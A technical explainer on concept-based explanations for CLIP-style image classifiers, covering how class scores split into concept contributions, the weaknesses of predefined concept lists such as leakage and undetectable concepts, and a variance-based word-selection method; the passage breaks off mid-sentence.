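# Explaining CLIP-style image classifiers with concepts selected by the model

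## What CLIP computes and what a concept explanation says about it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and other laboratories have since built many models with the same design. To classify an image, a CLIP-style model scores it against a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a husky" and "a photo of a wolf", and picks the class whose text scores highest. The model outputs only a score for each class, without giving reasons for the scores.

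A concept-based explanation describes a classifier's result in terms of visual properties that people can name, such as "antlers" or "snow", and gives a figure for how much each one added to the result. In much of the existing work, people write the list of candidate properties, or have a language model write it, before they examine the classifier. Other methods derive the concepts from the model itself, using its responses to images or the structure of the vectors it computes. In either case, the explanation is only as good as its link to the arithmetic inside the classifier, which is fairly simple for CLIP.

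### Two encoders and a shared space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a phrase. A final linear step in each network maps its vector into a shared space, where both vectors have the same number of entries and a program can compare them directly. The resulting vector is called the embedding of the image or text.

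CLIP measures the fit between two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formulas below assume that every embedding has been scaled to length 1, so cosine similarity is just the dot product.

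Training used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Of these N² similarities, N belong to real pairs and N² − N to mismatched ones. The training objective raises the similarities of real pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs, which is why the method is called contrastive. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. Nobody labelled features such as fur or snow, so if the embeddings encode them, they do so because it helped to match captions to images.

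The design is still widely used. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists applications besides classification, including image generation, object detection, segmentation, visual question answering and video understanding. Chatbots that accept pictures often process them with an encoder of this kind. According to *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), encoders with CLIP-type training are the most common choice, and many newer systems use a variant called SigLIP, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of against the whole batch. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) points out that the choice matters because the encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model. The design is also used for image search, since having two separate encoders lets an operator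 embed a whole collection once and store the result. *NeoMME* (2026) notes this advantage, but also that some recent models have dropped the separate vision encoder altogether.

### Two ways to classify

Zero-shot classification needs no training on the task. The user writes a text for each class, usually the class name after "a photo of a", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a constant, which *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives as 100, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. The constant matters when reading an explanation because it lets differences in the second decimal place decide predictions. A lead of 0.01 in similarity becomes odds of about 2.7 to 1, and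 a lead of 0.05 becomes odds of about 150 to 1.

On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the class texts. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by using the "a photo of a" template instead of bare names, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates. An explanation of a zero-shot prediction therefore holds for one set of class texts.

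The other way is a linear probe, which keeps the image encoder fixed, discards the class texts, and learns one vector per class from labelled images. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses one formula for both methods, in which a class's score is the similarity between the image embedding and a class vector. The class vector comes from the text encoder in zero-shot classification and from training in a linear probe.

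Zero-shot CLIP and the probe share an encoder and a formula, but their predictions differ a good deal. When Radford and colleagues fitted a probe to ImageNet, accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, so the predicted class changed for at least 9.2% of the test images. Average accuracy on seven other image collections fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 2.8 points on sketches. Radford and colleagues could not say confidently whether the probe had gained accuracy by exploiting spurious correlations in ImageNet. If it had, a correct explanation of the probe would include cues that zero-shot CLIP does not rely on.

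### Concepts, directions and activations

A concept is a property that a person can name or recognise in images. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) limits concepts to what one or two words can express, such as "coffee" or "birthday party". The concept vocabulary is the list of candidate concepts. SpLiCE's vocabulary has 15,000 entries, all frequent in image captions. On ImageNet, *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 4,751 phrases that the language model GPT-3 generated from the class names.

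Each concept needs a vector in the embedding space, called its concept direction. With CLIP, the easy way to get one is to run the concept's phrase through the text encoder. Example images also work. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), which explains ordinary image classifiers, averages the embeddings of image segments that show the concept and subtracts the average for segments that show other concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few active units, produces directions that initially have no names.

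The concept activation measures how strongly a concept registers in an image. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the image embedding and the concept direction, so a picture of a snowfield should have a high activation for "snow".

The more familiar kind of explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affected the score. If the heat map for a husky photograph highlights the ground around the dog's paws, the score might depend on the snow, the paws, or just a large white area, and the map would look the same in all three cases. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) object that saliency maps in general leave the user to supply the meaning of the highlighted region. Elisha and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of explanation as where a model attends versus what it perceives. Concept explanations have the opposite weakness,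 because a list of names doesn't show where anything is in the image. For the class "sea", the top concepts that Ozdemir and colleagues obtained included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible in the picture. *ConEx* and *CE-FAM* combine the two approaches by drawing a separate map for each concept.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) from work about a decade earlier. In such a model, one function, g, maps the image x to a set of concept values, and another, f, maps those values to a class. The prediction, f(g(x)), therefore depends on the image only through the concept values. Koh and colleagues trained one model on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts, and another on knee x-rays, with ten clinical variables as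 the concepts. On the bird photographs, their best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

The model loses those points, but it lets the user intervene. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct the model's value for bone spurs and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. Koh and colleagues caution that this edit shows how the model's output depends on its own concept values, not what causes arthritis.

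Their models needed people to annotate the training images with concepts. CLIP makes this unnecessary, since the similarity between an image and a phrase can serve as the activation. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to compute the activations for a list of phrases and then train a new linear classifier on them.

### How a class score splits into contributions

For zero-shot CLIP there is a route that trains no new classifier. Let z be the image embedding, t the text embedding of a class, and c₁, c₂, … the concept directions. Suppose that a weighted sum of concept directions comes close to the image embedding:

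z ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

The class score is the dot product z · t. A dot product distributes over a sum, so

z · t ≈ w₁(c₁ · t) + w₂(c₂ · t) + … + wₘ(cₘ · t)

Each term is one concept's contribution to the class, calculated by multiplying the concept's weight in the image by its similarity to the class text. For a given concept, the weight is the same for every class, and the similarity to a given class is the same for every image.

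Take an invented example with two concepts and two classes. The image has weight 0.5 for fur and 0.4 for snow.

| Concept | Weight in image | Similarity to "husky" | Similarity to "wolf" | Contribution to husky | Contribution to wolf | Husky minus wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Snow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Total | | | | 0.35 | 0.28 | +0.07 |

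Husky scores 0.35 and wolf 0.28, so the classifier predicts husky. An explanation that ranked concepts by weight would put fur first, but fur adds 0.05 more to the score for wolf than to the score for husky. Without snow, wolf would win by 0.20 to 0.15. A user who saw only "fur, snow" might conclude that the classifier had recognised the animal, when its prediction depended on the snow.

Fur adds 0.15 to the husky score, but it counts against husky in this comparison because it adds more to the other class's score. If the alternative were "sports car", which has almost nothing to do with fur, the same term would count in husky's favour. So an explanation of why the model chose a class has to specify the alternative.

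The derivation depends on the weighted sum being a close approximation. The part it misses is a leftover vector r, which adds a term r · t to the exact score. If that term favoured wolf by more than 0.07 in the example, CLIP would classify the image as "wolf", while the table would still show an explanation for "husky".

Bhalla and colleagues ran a small test of how well CLIP embeddings add up in this way. They pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank one, embedded the two originals and the combined image, and found the two weights that best rebuilt the combined embedding from the separate ones. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the even split that additivity would predict. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual embeddings averaged 0.76 (0.88 for pairs of texts). A cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the vector's squared length unaccounted for,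 so the sum is a usable but rough approximation. Image embeddings are also systematically offset from text embeddings, and methods of this type have to correct for that before they fit the weights.

Activations can't replace fitted weights, because concept directions overlap. An image whose embedding coincides with the direction for "dog" also has a high activation for "puppy", although a weighted sum can reproduce the embedding with "dog" alone. Ozdemir and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between concept directions in their vocabulary. They then scored each class by multiplying the image's activation for each concept by the class text's activation for it and summing the products. With the raw text directions, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet was 1.3% for the classes set aside for training and zero for the rest. After they adjusted the directions so that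 the sums reproduced CLIP's own scores, accuracy was 67.4% for the training classes and 69.0% for the rest, close to the original model's 68.0% and 70.7%.

### Three meanings of "important to the model"

Papers on this subject often call a concept important to the model, and the phrase covers three findings that need not go together.

The weakest claim is that the concept's activation varies across images. *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses this as a first filter, keeping the concepts whose activations have the highest variance over a dataset. This filter makes sense because a concept with the same activation everywhere can't be used to distinguish images. But the variance is calculated without the class text. In a set of dog photographs, the activation of "indoors" might vary widely, but if "indoors" is equally similar to "husky" and "wolf", it has no effect on the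 choice between them.

Another finding is that the concept has a large weight in a newly trained classifier, such as the linear layer of a bottleneck model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) explains that, for linear models in general, the size and sign of a coefficient give the strength and direction of a feature's influence, but that this reading is unreliable when features are correlated. If "snow" and "sled" nearly always occur together, training can move weight from one to the other with hardly any change in the predictions.

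Even a perfectly stable coefficient describes only the classifier it belongs to, so explaining a retrained classifier does not explain zero-shot CLIP. When zero-shot CLIP chooses between "husky" and "wolf", the choice depends only on the part of the image embedding that lies along the difference between the two text embeddings. The part perpendicular to that difference raises or lowers both scores equally. A newly trained classifier can also use the perpendicular part if it helps predict the labels.

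Experiments on other networks have found the same gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count from the image patches containing the objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though the probe decoded the count poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features used by both the probe and the model with features used only by the probe. Deleting the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the probe-only features, which disrupted the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour unchanged.

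None of this is an objection to using a retrained bottleneck as a classifier. Anyone who deploys one needs to know how it works, and can learn this from its coefficients. But presenting those coefficients as findings about CLIP is a mistake. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares methods on alignment with the original black box, among other criteria, and lists "No" for CBDebug, a method from the same year.

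The strongest finding is that changing the concept changes the original model's prediction. Elisha and colleagues test this by blanking out the image region where a concept appears and recording the relative fall in the class probability, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives an importance of 0.25. The test's main strength is that the original classifier makes all the predictions. Its drawback is that blanking out a region also removes everything else in it and leaves an image unlike an ordinary photograph.

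Ozdemir and colleagues edit the score instead. Removing the ten largest concept contributions changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. They conclude that CLIP itself uses these directions causally. The evidence is less direct than this conclusion implies, because they subtracted the terms from their rebuilt score, which picks the same class as CLIP on 92.9% of images in this dataset. The other 83.1% of images kept their predicted class without their ten largest contributions, and the team counts 490 active concepts in an average image.

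## What goes wrong when the concept list is written in advance

A predefined concept set, written before anyone examines the classifier, can describe classes such as huskies and wolves well but describe the classifier poorly, because its writer is thinking about the animals rather than the network.

### How the lists are made

The oldest way to get a concept list is to ask experts. The bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used come from CUB, a collection of photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "has wing color: blue". Labelling every photograph for every attribute is expensive, and few datasets have such labels.

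Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the experts with GPT-3. They asked it for each class's most important features for recognition, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The answers for "goldfish" included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". They then deleted long phrases, phrases too similar to a class name or to each other, and phrases that CLIP hardly responded to on the training images. This left 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 211 for the 200 bird species and 4,505 for ImageNet. One linear layer, trained to follow CLIP's image-text similarities, turns the image embedding into concept activations. A second linear layer predicts the class, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72%, compared with 76% for the network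 they started from.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) describes LaBo, a system that works on a larger scale. It collects 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, cuts them into short phrases and keeps 50 per class, or 50,000 for ImageNet. One phrase for "badger" is "black-and-white striped fur". LaBo favours phrases that CLIP matches to only a few classes and that together cover the range of candidates. It uses CLIP's similarities as the activations and trains only the final layer. With all the training images of 11 datasets it averaged 85.7%, a little below a linear probe's 87.4%, and with one training image per class it beat the probe by 63.4% to 51.7%. These results show that lists of this kind make good classifiers, but accuracy doesn't measure how well they explain a classification.

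### What a list leaves out

An explanation can use only the concepts on its list. If a husky classifier depends on snow and the list covers only fur, ears and muzzle, snow cannot appear in the explanation, and its effect may be attributed to a listed concept that tends to occur with it. Asking what is commonly seen around a husky would probably add snow to the list, but probably not a photographer's watermark, which few people would think of when asked about dogs.

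Some properties are missing from the list because they are hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues' model classified a barn spider as a European garden spider, an error they traced to the lack of a suitable concept. They expect the same problem with the fine patterns that distinguish some snakes. Other gaps come from the source of the list. When Oikarinen and colleagues used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, instead of GPT-3, accuracy on the bird dataset fell from 74.3% to 2.2%, because ConceptNet could not supply concepts for names such as "Groove billed Ani".

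A collapse like that is easy to notice. But accuracy often holds up, because the missing information ends up in the activations of other concepts, whose names don't describe it. This is called leakage, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that leaving out relevant concepts can greatly increase it.

### Concepts that the model cannot detect

A list may also name the right property but one the model can't detect. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a part, such as a tail or an arch, depends on the part being in the picture. They compared images of a class that show the part with images of the same class that don't, and with images of a second class that lacks the part.

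| Images | Part visible | Same class, part absent | Second class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet objects | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons within the first class in which the images without the part scored higher, so chance would give 0.50. CLIP's score separates one class from another, but it barely separates images with the part from images without it. The test is somewhat harsh because the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A bottleneck built on these scores still reached 73.6% accuracy on ImageNet, although its activations hardly detect the parts they are named after.

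Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared CLIP's concept labels with expert labels, measuring precision (how many of the labels it assigns are right) and recall (how many of the true labels it finds). CLIP had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.58 on the birds, 0.58 and 0.65 on celebrity faces, and only 0.32 and 0.30 on computer-generated shapes. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, scored 0.97 and 0.90 on the birds, so their attributes are visible enough to detect. Debole and colleagues suspect that CLIP scored poorly on the shapes because they look unlike its training images, since its training text surely included the words for colours and shapes.

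The problem is older than CLIP. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the features of a ResNet18, an ordinary image network, and scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with those concepts. The median was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. One existing method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, which were all harder to detect than a bathroom.

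Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. They reason that a network which recognises bathrooms better than countertops probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by its countertop. The argument isn't conclusive, because weak evidence from many objects can add up to a confident answer, but it does count against an explanation based on one or two such objects.

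Oikarinen and colleagues got a more favourable result when they showed people the ten images with the highest activation for each of their 4,505 ImageNet concepts. In 76.4% of ratings, people agreed that the name fitted the images. But a unit that responded only to badgers would also pass this test under the name "striped fur", which badgers have. The comparison by Kazmierczak and colleagues is stricter because it holds the class fixed.

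### Descriptions of the class, not of the model

GPT-3 describes classes using general knowledge, much of which isn't visible in a photograph. One of LaBo's three highest-weighted phrases for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". The top three for the Barberton daisy include a statement that it was named after the city of Barberton and a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion.

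Yang and colleagues had annotators judge the top phrases on all 11 datasets. On average, a phrase applied to 24.0% of the images annotators saw from its own class, and to 14.1% of the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for it. Some images were low-resolution, which lowered both figures. When phrases were picked at random from the candidates, the second figure was higher, at 22.5%, so selecting phrases that separate the classes well made CLIP's use of them agree less with people's judgments. The annotators marked only 4.8% of the phrases as non-visual, but *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* (2024) tested whether concepts were visually discriminative, and about a third of LaBo's failed.

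In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the content of such descriptions affects CLIP's accuracy. They started from a zero-shot method that extends each class name with several GPT-3 descriptions, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averages their similarities to the image. The method appears interpretable because each description has its own score. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters. Average accuracy on eight datasets was 57.34% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. On two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions scored 0.2 and 0.6 points higher than the random text.

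Much of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several texts. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average, a change that should help if CLIP can pick out the relevant property. Adding written descriptions to random text and a broad category such as "food" did raise average accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%, but Roth and colleagues attribute the descriptions' effect mostly to another form of noise averaging. Although a particular description could still matter for a particular image, the experiment shows that a gain in accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the properties described, and CLIP can even favour uninformative descriptions.

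### Leakage

In a bottleneck with two linear layers, leakage can take over completely. Let z be the image embedding, C the matrix that turns it into concept activations, and F the final layer. The class scores are then

F(Cz) = (FC)z

and the product FC is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear probe on z. If there are at least as many independent concept directions as entries in z, some choice of F will reproduce any probe exactly, whatever names the concepts have. *VLG-CBM* (2024) includes a theorem for the case in which C consists of random numbers: the expected error in copying a linear classifier falls steadily as concepts are added, and reaches zero when their number equals the length of the embedding. For the original CLIP models that length is at most 1,024, far below the size of the ImageNet lists. Limits on the final layer make the copying harder, such as the 25 to 35 concepts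 per class in the label-free model.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* with two irrelevant vocabularies, one of random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and one of words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. With either, a linear bottleneck exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 91.3% for a direct probe. They then added a non-linear step inside the layer that computes the activations, so that the matrices no longer merge. With this change, an irrelevant vocabulary lowers accuracy by about 25 points. But the non-linear model scored 85.5% with a relevant list, so it still gets roughly 60% with nonsense words, on a task where guessing gets 1%. The change therefore reduces leakage without removing it, and Tapli and colleagues call for further checks.

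Debole and colleagues measured leakage against expert labels. They ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trained two simple classifiers on the first few. One used the true concept values and the other used the model's activations. If the activations of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about the class. The researchers repeated this with more and more concepts and averaged the gaps to get a score called LEAK, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table compares a bottleneck trained on expert labels with a label-free one that learned from CLIP, both using the same expert vocabulary. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

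| Images | Concept labels from | Class F1 | Concept accuracy | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Faces | Experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The two models predict classes about equally well, but their concept accuracy differs greatly. The results on faces show that expert labels don't prevent leakage either. The last row shows that LEAK can be near zero even when the activations are mostly wrong. LEAK counts only what the activations reveal beyond the true attributes, and the true bird attributes already reveal a lot about the species.

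Parisini and colleagues have since proposed two measures that *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) both apply. Concept-task leakage compares how much a concept's predicted value ĉ and its true value c each reveal about the class y:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison for pairs of concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), concept-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the worst of four designs. The best design scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so leakage would not have helped its predictions.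 All these measures need true concept labels, which people who use a GPT-3 list usually don't have.

Researchers can sometimes infer leakage without labels. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), an ordinary network trained on CLIP's embeddings amplified gender bias by 8.7%, and a concept bottleneck amplified it by 8.2%, although most of its concepts had nothing to do with gender. Leakage is a plausible reason, but some concepts that don't mention gender may be more common in pictures of men or women.

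### The choice of images and the number of concepts

Many methods learn what a concept looks like, or how it relates to a class, from a separate set of labelled images called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same method to explain one scene classifier twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. A second method, which names individual units of the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. A third method learns a direction for each concept from examples. The directions it learned for the same concept from the two datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. One likely reason for these differences is that the datasets contain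 different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

CLIP avoids part of this problem, because the text encoder gives "dog" the same direction whatever images the analyst has. The label-free method still depends on the images to drop concepts, standardise the activations and train the final layer. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data.

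They also studied how many concepts people can handle. Each of 125 participants saw ten images, ticked the concepts present in each, and used the resulting class scores to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, people found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46 seconds. Their guesses were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32, hardly better than the 60.0% accuracy of participants who saw only example images for each class. When they could choose the size of an explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept more concepts. The limit on how many concepts people can handle applies equally when the model selects them.

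### The case for writing the list first

Some questions require a list written in advance. Suppose a dermatologist suspects that a skin-cancer classifier responds to the ruler that doctors sometimes place beside a lesion. The dermatologist can test this directly by putting "ruler" on the list and measuring its effect. A method that discovers its own concepts may return nothing that resembles a ruler, which would leave the suspicion untested. Naming the concept beforehand also keeps the analyst from searching through hundreds of discovered concepts for the few that offer an appealing explanation.

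A prewritten list can also follow a profession's own vocabulary. Tapli and colleagues give the example of a haematologist specifying the cell features that matter for a diagnosis, and note that concepts discovered from image content can miss context and relations between things. For specialised fields such as medicine, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend expert concept labels, where they exist, over their own label-free method. Human-chosen concepts have sometimes done worse than automatic ones, but in tests by Debole and colleagues, the model with expert labels had the most accurate concepts on all three datasets. Much of the evidence against predefined sets actually shows a problem with using CLIP to label the concepts.

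A fixed list also makes models easier to compare. Debole and colleagues could attribute differences between five models to the way each learned its concepts, because all five used the same vocabulary. They had to leave out a method based on a sparse autoencoder because nobody can specify its concepts in advance.

The two approaches differ only in degree. Automatic methods also start from material that people wrote or collected, such as caption words, word lists and training images, and a sparse autoencoder's units get their names from human language. The model also influences the predefined sets described here. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped "legs" and "passengers" from the CIFAR-10 list because CLIP hardly responded to them, and LaBo uses CLIP's similarities to choose among GPT-3's phrases.

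### Signs that a list is failing

The most revealing check is to replace the concept list with the same number of random strings and retrain the bottleneck. If accuracy hardly changes, it does not come from the concept names. Tapli and colleagues want such comparisons to become standard.

One way to check a concept list is to have the language model write it a second time. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this for ImageNet, both lists gave 71.9% accuracy, but the explanations for the same images used partly different concepts with different weights. Accuracy did not reveal this difference, so the explanations themselves need to be compared.

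Tapli and colleagues also offer a check that needs no training. It standardises each concept's activations, takes the 100 strongest for an image, converts them to probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when none do. On the ImageNet subset, the GPT-3 list scored 3.66, the Roman-law words 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the birds, the expert attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman-law words 4.49, so even when a list suits the task, its concepts may barely stand out in the model's activations. These figures come from SAIL, another image-text model, and a threshold set for one model does not apply to another.

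A single explanation can also show signs of a poor concept list: its top concepts are things nobody could see in a photograph, or a large share of the score comes from concepts outside the top few. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed the limit on concepts per class, the explanation for a picture of a poodle listed "a cygnet" and "a marshmallow" among its main concepts, and some 4,500 other concepts supplied nearly all of the score.

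The few concepts on which a conclusion depends are worth testing on images of one class with and without the named property, taken at similar distances so that close-ups don't distort the result. If a concept's activations are about the same in both groups, the explanation should not use that name.

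## Filtering a large word list by the model's responses to images

An analyst can avoid writing a word list for each task by starting with a vocabulary far larger than any task needs and keeping only the words that the model responds to. Chenming Shang and three colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed an early version of this in *Understanding Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They wanted to find the concepts that matter in CLIP's own decisions, without human assumptions about what those concepts should be. Their Concept Selection Model (CSM) cuts nearly 14,000 words down to two per class. The first stage keeps the words whose activations vary most from image to image, and the second trains a classifier to find which of those are useful for the task. The selected words make a good classifier, but the evidence that they explain CLIP is much weaker.

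### The vocabulary and the long tail

The words come from a collection of 108,249 photographs described in *Visual Genome* (2016). Paid workers drew boxes around parts of each photograph and wrote a short phrase for each box. Other workers then split the phrases into objects, attributes and relationships. Shang and colleagues kept the 13,933 nouns and adjectives and left out the relationships. They wanted the list to cover the everyday world in the smallest possible units, although some entries, such as "fishing boat", have two words.

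A word's activation on an image is the dot product w · f, where w is the word's text embedding, scaled to length 1, and f is the image embedding. Shang and colleagues used ViT-L/14, one of the larger original CLIP models, to compute every activation for the training images of eight datasets. These were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the five parts of LAD, an attribute research collection, which cover animals, electronics, food, hairstyles and vehicles. Tiny-ImageNet served only as a reference for the variances.

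Shang and colleagues then calculated the variance of each word's activation (the average squared distance from its mean) for each dataset. About 1,000 words had a variance above 0.3 and about 4,000 had one above 0.2, while the rest formed a long tail below that. The rankings of words by variance were similar across the datasets of everyday objects, with rank correlations above 0.77, but the correlation between animals and electronics was only 0.3. They conclude that CLIP relies on a small fraction of the available concepts.

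The counts don't establish that. Some 3,000 words lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so there is no sharp break between the words that matter and the rest. The words also overlap heavily. According to *A-TPT* (2025), ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 entries, so at most 768 of the 13,933 word vectors can be linearly independent. "Dog" and "puppy" count as two high-variance words even if they reflect the same property.

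### Stage one: the most variable word first

Because of this overlap, simply taking the 1,000 words with the highest variance would fill the list with synonyms. Stage one therefore picks one word at a time and removes its direction from the images before picking the next:

1. Compute the activation of every word in every image.
2. Pick the word w* whose activation has the highest variance.
3. Replace each image embedding f with f − (f · w*)w*, which has no component along w*.
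4. Repeat until there are 1,000 words.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the effect. It has four images, with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (0.96, 0.28), and three words.

| Word | Direction | Activations in the four images | Variance | Variance once "dog" is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, 0.8, 0, 0.96 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Puppy | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96, 0.936, 0.28, 1 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
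| Grass | (0, 1) | 0, 0.6, 1, 0.28 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

"Dog" has the highest variance, so it comes first. Removing its direction sets the first entry of every image to zero, leaving (0, 0), (0, 0.6), (0, 1) and (0, 0.28). "Puppy" loses most of its variance because its direction is close to that of "dog", while "grass" is at right angles to "dog" and keeps all of its variance. "Grass" therefore comes second. It would have done so without the removal, but the removal can change the order of later words. It lowers the variance of "puppy" from 0.089 to 0.011, so an unrelated word with a variance of 0.05 would now come before "puppy".

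The surviving word in the explanation stands for a whole group. If "puppy" had varied slightly more than "dog" in these images, it would have entered the list and pushed "dog" down, and the explanation would mention puppies in photographs of old dogs.

Step 3 of the published algorithm mistakenly subtracts w* multiplied by the cosine of f and w*, where an exact projection needs the dot product instead of the cosine. The two agree only when f has length 1, which is true of the images in the first round of the example but not in the second. In the second round, the second image is (0, 0.6). Its cosine with "grass" is 1, so the published formula subtracts (0, 1) and leaves (0, −0.4) instead of zero. Across the four images, "grass" would keep a variance of 0.091 after its own removal and be selected again in the third round.

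Even with the dot product, the removal isn't permanent. Suppose the algorithm removes "dog" and later "puppy". The image (0, 1) then loses 0.28 × (0.96, 0.28) and becomes about (−0.27, 0.92), so it again has a "dog" activation, now −0.27. If every removal lasted, nothing would remain of the images after 768 independent words, and in a list of 1,000 the algorithm would have no variance left for choosing the other 232. The late picks therefore depend on small leftovers, and their order deserves little weight.

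Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, avoid both problems with a related rule. At each step they add the word that most reduces the total error
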